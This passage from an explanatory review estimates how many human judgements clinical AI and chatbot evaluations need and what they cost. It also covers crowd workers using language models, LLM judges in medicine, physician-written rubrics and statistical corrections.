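Syfrah (2025) gives a start date of December 5, 2025, a planned finish in May 2026, and about 45 minutes of work for each clinician. It lists four cases from each source, eight in total, while the protocol has nine. The team expected results in 2026, but the record, last updated in February, contains none. The team calls the study "Phase 1b", a drug development term for early trials in people, but no patient will receive treatment on AVA's advice. Even a clear pass would therefore leave AVA at the stage RL-DITR had reached before doctors began using it on the ward.

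## What human judgements cost and how many are needed

The planned test of AVA would use some 260 hours of clinicians' time. Most of the studies described so far were far smaller, and several could not show whether one policy was better than another. For chatbots, a few hundred more ratings would often have helped and would have cost several hundred dollars. Clinical judgements take longer, and fewer people can give them. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of recommendations are harmful, clinicians would have to review about 300 and find none harmful. Language models can do some of this work, but they do worst on questions where experts disagree.

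### People, judgements and hours

| Study | People | Judgements | Hours of their time | Minutes per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot ratings, 2020 | 80 crowd workers | 600 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Consultants' sepsis doses, 2020 | 3 consultants | About 90 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Thinking aloud, 2023 | 24 clinicians | 96 | 12.6 | 8 |
| Prescribing experiment, 2023 | 86 doctors | 1,376 | 65 | 3 |
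| Simulated ward, 2025 | 38 physicians | 228 | 38 | 10 |
| Test of AVA, planned | 350 clinicians | 3,150 | 260 | 5 |

In the prescribing experiment, the doctors spent about 80 seconds on each case, so prescribing took 31 hours. But Nagendran and colleagues report that sessions lasted about 45 minutes, so the doctors spent 65 hours in all. A quarter of the cases were practice, so each usable prescription took nearly four minutes of a doctor's time. The simulated ward was slower and needed two researchers throughout.

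Festor and colleagues paid their physicians but do not report how much, and Nagendran and colleagues give no rate either. Crowd workers on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, earned £9 an hour in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) and $16 an hour in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026).

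*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) compares ways to evaluate chatbots. Experienced annotators earned about $20 an hour for judging finished conversations. Scoring a whole conversation on eight qualities took 2.8 minutes and cost about $0.93. Side-by-side comparison took 4.4 minutes per conversation ($1.47), scoring every reply took 19.9 minutes ($6.63), and marking each reply for specific faults, such as self-contradiction, took 15.2 minutes ($5.07). Annotators agreed more closely about most of these faults than about general scores, and the faults explained more of the difference between good and bad conversations. The researchers still consider whole-conversation scores the most cost-effective measure of overall quality, but a developer who wants to know what to fix has reason to pay for fault marking.

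Careless raters add to the cost. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers decided whether "they" referred to one person or several, at $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to discard the answers of 23 of the 41 workers but still paid them, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost less, at $68.75 per 100.

### How many ratings separate two chatbots

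The usual formula for the number of ratings each chatbot needs is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84.

Jaques and colleagues give a 95% interval of ±0.46 around their baseline's quality score, from 40 ratings. Such an interval extends $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ either side of the average, so $\sigma$ is 0.46 × √40 / 1.96, or about 1.5 points. To detect a half-point difference on the 7-point scale, each chatbot would need

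$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2 \times 1.5^2}{0.5^2} \approx 141$$

With 40 ratings per chatbot, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.94 points or more. The baseline scored 0.42 points higher for quality than the best chatbot trained by reinforcement learning. If that was the true difference, the study had about a 24% chance of finding it significant, and it would have needed 200 ratings per chatbot for an 80% chance. The lack of a significant difference in quality is therefore weak evidence that the two chatbots were equally good.

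At the rates in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, 141 ratings for each of two chatbots would cost about $260, or $600 if the researchers discarded as many workers as in the pronoun study. Live conversations would cost more because they take longer than reading. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many ratings and cost about four times as much.

### When one rater gives several ratings

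The formula assumes independent ratings. Five scores from one strict worker contain less information than scores from five different people. If each worker rates the same chatbot $m$ times, and two ratings by the same worker have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of ratings needed becomes

$$n_{\text{repeated}} = n\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

With five ratings per worker and a correlation of 0.3, the 141 ratings become 310, from 62 workers.

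Repeated rating can also save work if each worker rates both chatbots. A strict worker then marks both down, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. If every worker rates each chatbot once, the number of workers needed is $n(1-\rho)$, or about 99 in this example. The MIT workers each rated several chatbots, so comparing the scores each worker gave to different chatbots might have detected smaller gaps than the published intervals suggest.

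Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled existing ratings to see how many ratings researchers need to distinguish a model from a copy with 30% of its answers randomly altered. In one dataset of social media comments, the same people rated every comment in a batch of 20. An analysis that ignored this needed 500 ratings on most measures, but one that accounted for it needed 1,000 to 2,500. In another dataset, 123 people all rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for one measure rose from 0.019 to 0.045 when the analysis accounted for who gave each rating. Many published evaluations do not record who gave each rating, so nobody can reanalyse them this way.

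### What 90 clinical judgements can distinguish

The 2020 pilot with three consultants produced 90 judgements of each policy, from 30 decisions about 10 patients. To compare two policies' shares of acceptable doses, $p_1$ and $p_2$, the formula becomes

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

When shares are around 60%, 90 independent judgements per policy are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points. But the pilot had nine judgements about each patient. If two judgements about the same patient have a correlation of 0.3, the correction for repeated ratings is 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4, so the 90 judgements are equivalent to about 26 independent ones. The smallest difference they can reliably detect is then 37 points. The largest gap in the pilot was 23 points, between the recorded doctors and the AI Clinician on vasopressors.

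For fluid, the newer policy led the recorded doctors by less than seven points. Detecting this gap would take about 840 independent judgements per policy. The consultants' answers applied to every policy, so a paired analysis could use fewer. It would need about 350, for example, if the policy's doses and the doctors' doses received different verdicts in 20% of judgements. The judgements should come from many patients, because asking more consultants about the same 10 would reveal little about how the policy treats anyone else.

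### Three hundred reviews and no harm

Small studies are even less suited to finding rare errors. About 2% of the AI Clinician's decisions were dangerous under the written rules described earlier. At that rate, a random sample of 30 decisions has a 55% chance of containing no dangerous ones (0.98^30).

If a fraction $p$ of recommendations is harmful, the chance that $n$ independent ones are all harmless is $(1-p)^n$. To support a harm rate below 1% with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5% when $p$ is 0.01:

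$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 299$$

One harmful recommendation in the sample raises the number of reviews needed from 299 to 473, and two raise it to 628. At the simulated ward's pace of 10 minutes per review, 299 reviews would take about 50 hours. Supporting a claim that the rate of harmful recommendations is below one in 1,000 would take 2,995 reviews, or about 500 hours.

These numbers hold only if reviewers recognise every harmful dose. Physicians on the simulated ward stopped 83% of unsafe doses, and at that rate the test needs 360 reviews rather than 299. If reviewers caught only half of subtler errors, it would need about 600. The physicians also stopped 29% of safe doses, so they would object to about 100 of the 360 even if all were harmless. Someone would then have to examine each objection, which adds to the cost, and that second judgement may also be wrong. The result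 applies only to harm that a reviewer can recognise from the record and to the kind of patients in the sample.

### Crowd workers who use language models

Cheap ratings may not come from people. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 of 100 had noticed answers that came from a language model. More may have received such answers without noticing, since the figure was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience.

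Crowd workers' use of language models depends heavily on the marketplace. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded keystrokes and pasting in a survey of 250 people in July and August 2025. They suspected language model use in under 10% of participants on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk, which supplied the raters for many of the chatbot studies. On Prolific, they found no sign of it among participants asked not to use AI. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste made the answers worse. Xu and Malkin could not confirm which answers came from a model. They also studied written answers, and a worker has less to gain from using a model to pick a number from 1 to 7.

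Programs that complete whole surveys seem to be rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study by Prolific that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots. Prolific has a financial interest in the result, and outside researchers cannot check its detection tool.

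The MIT ratings date from 2019 and 2020, before language model tools were common. A team that repeated the study on Mechanical Turk today might find that some workers had used a language model to hold their conversations. The deliberately broken chatbot that Ji and colleagues used to catch careless workers might not help, because a language model would probably give its nonsense a low score.

### Language models as judges

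Researchers can also get judgements directly from a language model, which is cheap. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* cites a large annotation project that cost $104 in fees. Sometimes the model's judgements are also better than a crowd's. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with 165 crowd workers on text classification tasks from published papers. The models agreed with the original human annotators about as well as those annotators agreed with one another, while the crowd workers agreed with the original annotators less. For empathy in dialogue, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a median weighted kappa of only 0.33 between crowd workers and experts, and the crowd's ratings were too generous.

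In medicine, how closely LLM judges agree with experts depends heavily on the task. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 articles and finds agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks. On complex clinical reasoning, it falls to about the level of agreement among experts.

Language models used as judges are poor at detecting what an answer leaves out. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether they could identify chatbot answers that clinicians considered incomplete. The area under the curve (AUC), here the chance that a judge ranks an incomplete answer below a complete one, was between 0.49 and 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians using these rankings would have had to read over 90% of all the answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work.

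Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested whether language models acting as judges notice errors in the work of AI agents that use patient records. She copied correct records of the agents' actions and inserted one error into each copy, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped blood test. Six models then judged 416 faulty records and the correct originals. The table gives the results when the judges were told to check every step. Its last two columns show, in percentage points, how much more often they flagged the faulty version than the original.

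| What the judge saw | Correct records flagged | Error left the final answer unchanged | Error changed the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 54% | −1 | 0 |
| Also the agent's actions | 39% | 46 | 16 |
| Also the data the agent retrieved | 7% | 81 | 68 |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 6% | 81 | 59 |

A judge that saw only the final answer flagged more than half of the correct records and flagged faulty ones no more often. Its detection rate on faulty records alone would have looked respectable, so evaluating a judge requires correct examples as well as faulty ones. Showing judges the agent's reasoning made them worse at spotting misreported values, perhaps because the reasoning gave a plausible explanation for the wrong number. A model with extra medical training did worse than the general model it was based on, and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

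The judges and a rule-based checker together caught 97% of the errors. That figure is inflated, because the checker's rules cover much the same kinds of error that Ghafouri inserted. She also tested the judges against known errors rather than clinicians' verdicts, so a judge that did well here could still be a poor guide to sepsis doses, which have no known right answers.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) also warns that a judge from the same family as the model it grades may miss the errors that both tend to make. Adding more judges of the same kind would not correct this. Some developers also train models on a judge's verdicts. Ghafouri mentions Doctor-R1, a clinical program whose reward comes partly from a language model's assessment of safety. A judge used in training could not then serve as an independent check, as with the thumbs-up ratings of GPT-4o.

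### Physician-written rubrics

A rubric narrows the judge's task. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own list of criteria written by physicians. An answer might gain seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose. GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion, so developers can reuse the physicians' criteria to grade any number of models.

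The agreement measure is macro-F1. For each verdict, "met" and "not met", F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the times the grader correctly gave that verdict, $FP$ the times it gave the verdict wrongly, and $FN$ the times it should have given it but did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the two values. As *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, explains, this makes it less sensitive than raw agreement to one verdict being much more common. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

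GPT-4.1's grades scored 0.709 when compared with physicians' grades. In a sample of 3,000 grades, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found scores of 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians compared with one another. The model is therefore about as good a stand-in for a physician as another physician, but physicians agree with one another only modestly. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians gave 60,896 grades and disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of grades were "met", random grading at that rate would produce disagreement about 35% of the time, so kappa is roughly 0.36.

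Physicians agreed about clearly good answers and disagreed about borderline ones. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times higher when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, so better-written cases could reduce disagreement a little. Replacing unusually strict or lenient graders would not, because differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Even that small share matters when each physician gives about 327 grades, because the correction for repeated ratings is then 1 + 326 × 0.024 ≈ 8.8. For estimating an average pass rate, the 60,896 grades therefore give only about as much precision as 6,900 independent ones.

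Rubrics also miss harms that their writers did not foresee. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to grade the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results against 41,180 criteria, far more than they could have checked by hand. Where a rubric anticipated a specific false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries contained one. That figure excludes harmful claims that no physician had thought to list.

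### Estimating ratings from logged data

A third substitute uses ratings that people have already given to other policies. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, describe OPEHF, a method of estimating how people would rate a new policy without letting them try it. People usually give one rating at the end, while off-policy evaluation works better with a reward at each step. OPEHF therefore divides each final rating $G$ into estimated rewards for the individual steps:

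$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t\,\hat{r}_t = G$$

Many sets of rewards $\hat{r}_t$ would satisfy this equation, so OPEHF favours those that give similar rewards to similar situations and actions. A standard estimator, such as importance sampling or fitted Q evaluation, then uses these rewards in place of the original ones.

Gao and colleagues tested OPEHF with four people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes implanted in their brains. For each patient, six policies adjusted the strength of the electrical stimulation. The patient's satisfaction rating, from 1 to 10, made up half of the final score, and hand speed and tremor made up the rest. To establish the true scores, they tested each policy for more than 100 minutes, which took at least 40 hours in total. OPEHF's estimates had smaller errors and ranked the policies better than simpler ways of handling the final score.

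The policies' ordinary reward could not have replaced the patients' scores. Policies that earned more reward tended to get lower scores from patients, although six policies are too few to be sure. The correlation between reward and score across the policies ranged from −0.28 to −0.60 for the four patients. Gao and colleagues attribute the negative sign to the reward consisting only of penalties, but that cannot be the reason, since subtracting a constant from every reward leaves a correlation unchanged.

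The second test used 1,288 students on a statistics course. The "human feedback" was the change in their exam grades, which is an outcome rather than an opinion. With importance sampling, OPEHF raised the rank correlation between estimated and true results from at most 0.47 to 0.80. There were only four policies to rank, and a ranking of four that is correct except for one swapped pair of neighbours scores exactly 0.80. OPEHF was no better overall at identifying the best policy, which is often what a developer most needs. With importance sampling, the policy it ranked first was slightly worse than the one chosen by the simpler methods.

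OPEHF also needs records in which people rated policies similar to the new one, so it shares the weaknesses of other off-policy evaluation when the new policy acts in unfamiliar ways. It is designed for ratings from the people who used the policy. Gao and colleagues expect that using ratings from third parties such as clinicians would require substantial changes to the method, because two clinicians may rate the same treatment differently.

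### Correcting cheap judgements with a few human ones

Researchers can combine a cheap judge with a small number of people. The judge scores every conversation, people score a random sample, and the sample corrects the judge's average:

$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{h} + b\,(\bar{j}_{\text{all}} - \bar{j}_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average human score in the sample, and $\bar{j}_{\text{all}}$ and $\bar{j}_{\text{sample}}$ are the judge's average scores for all conversations and for the sample. The coefficient $b$ comes from a regression of human scores on the judge's scores. If the judge scores every conversation too high by the same amount, the error cancels out.

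If the judge has plenty of conversations to score, the number of human ratings needed falls to $1-r^2$ of the original, where $r$ is the correlation between human and judge scores for individual conversations. A correlation of 0.7 reduces the 141 ratings per chatbot to about 72, but one of 0.3 reduces them only to 128. Many published correlations are between chatbots' average scores, and these correlations can be high even when human and judge scores for individual conversations are only weakly correlated.

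Agnoli and colleagues made a similar correction when they used a program to check whether web pages supported the statements that cited them. They checked 100 statements by hand, and their judgements matched the program's on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, they found support that the program had missed, so its raw figure was too low. After correcting for this, they estimated that 56.7% of the cited statements had support. A sample of 100 can reveal a common bias, but it would probably miss an error that occurs once in 1,000 statements.
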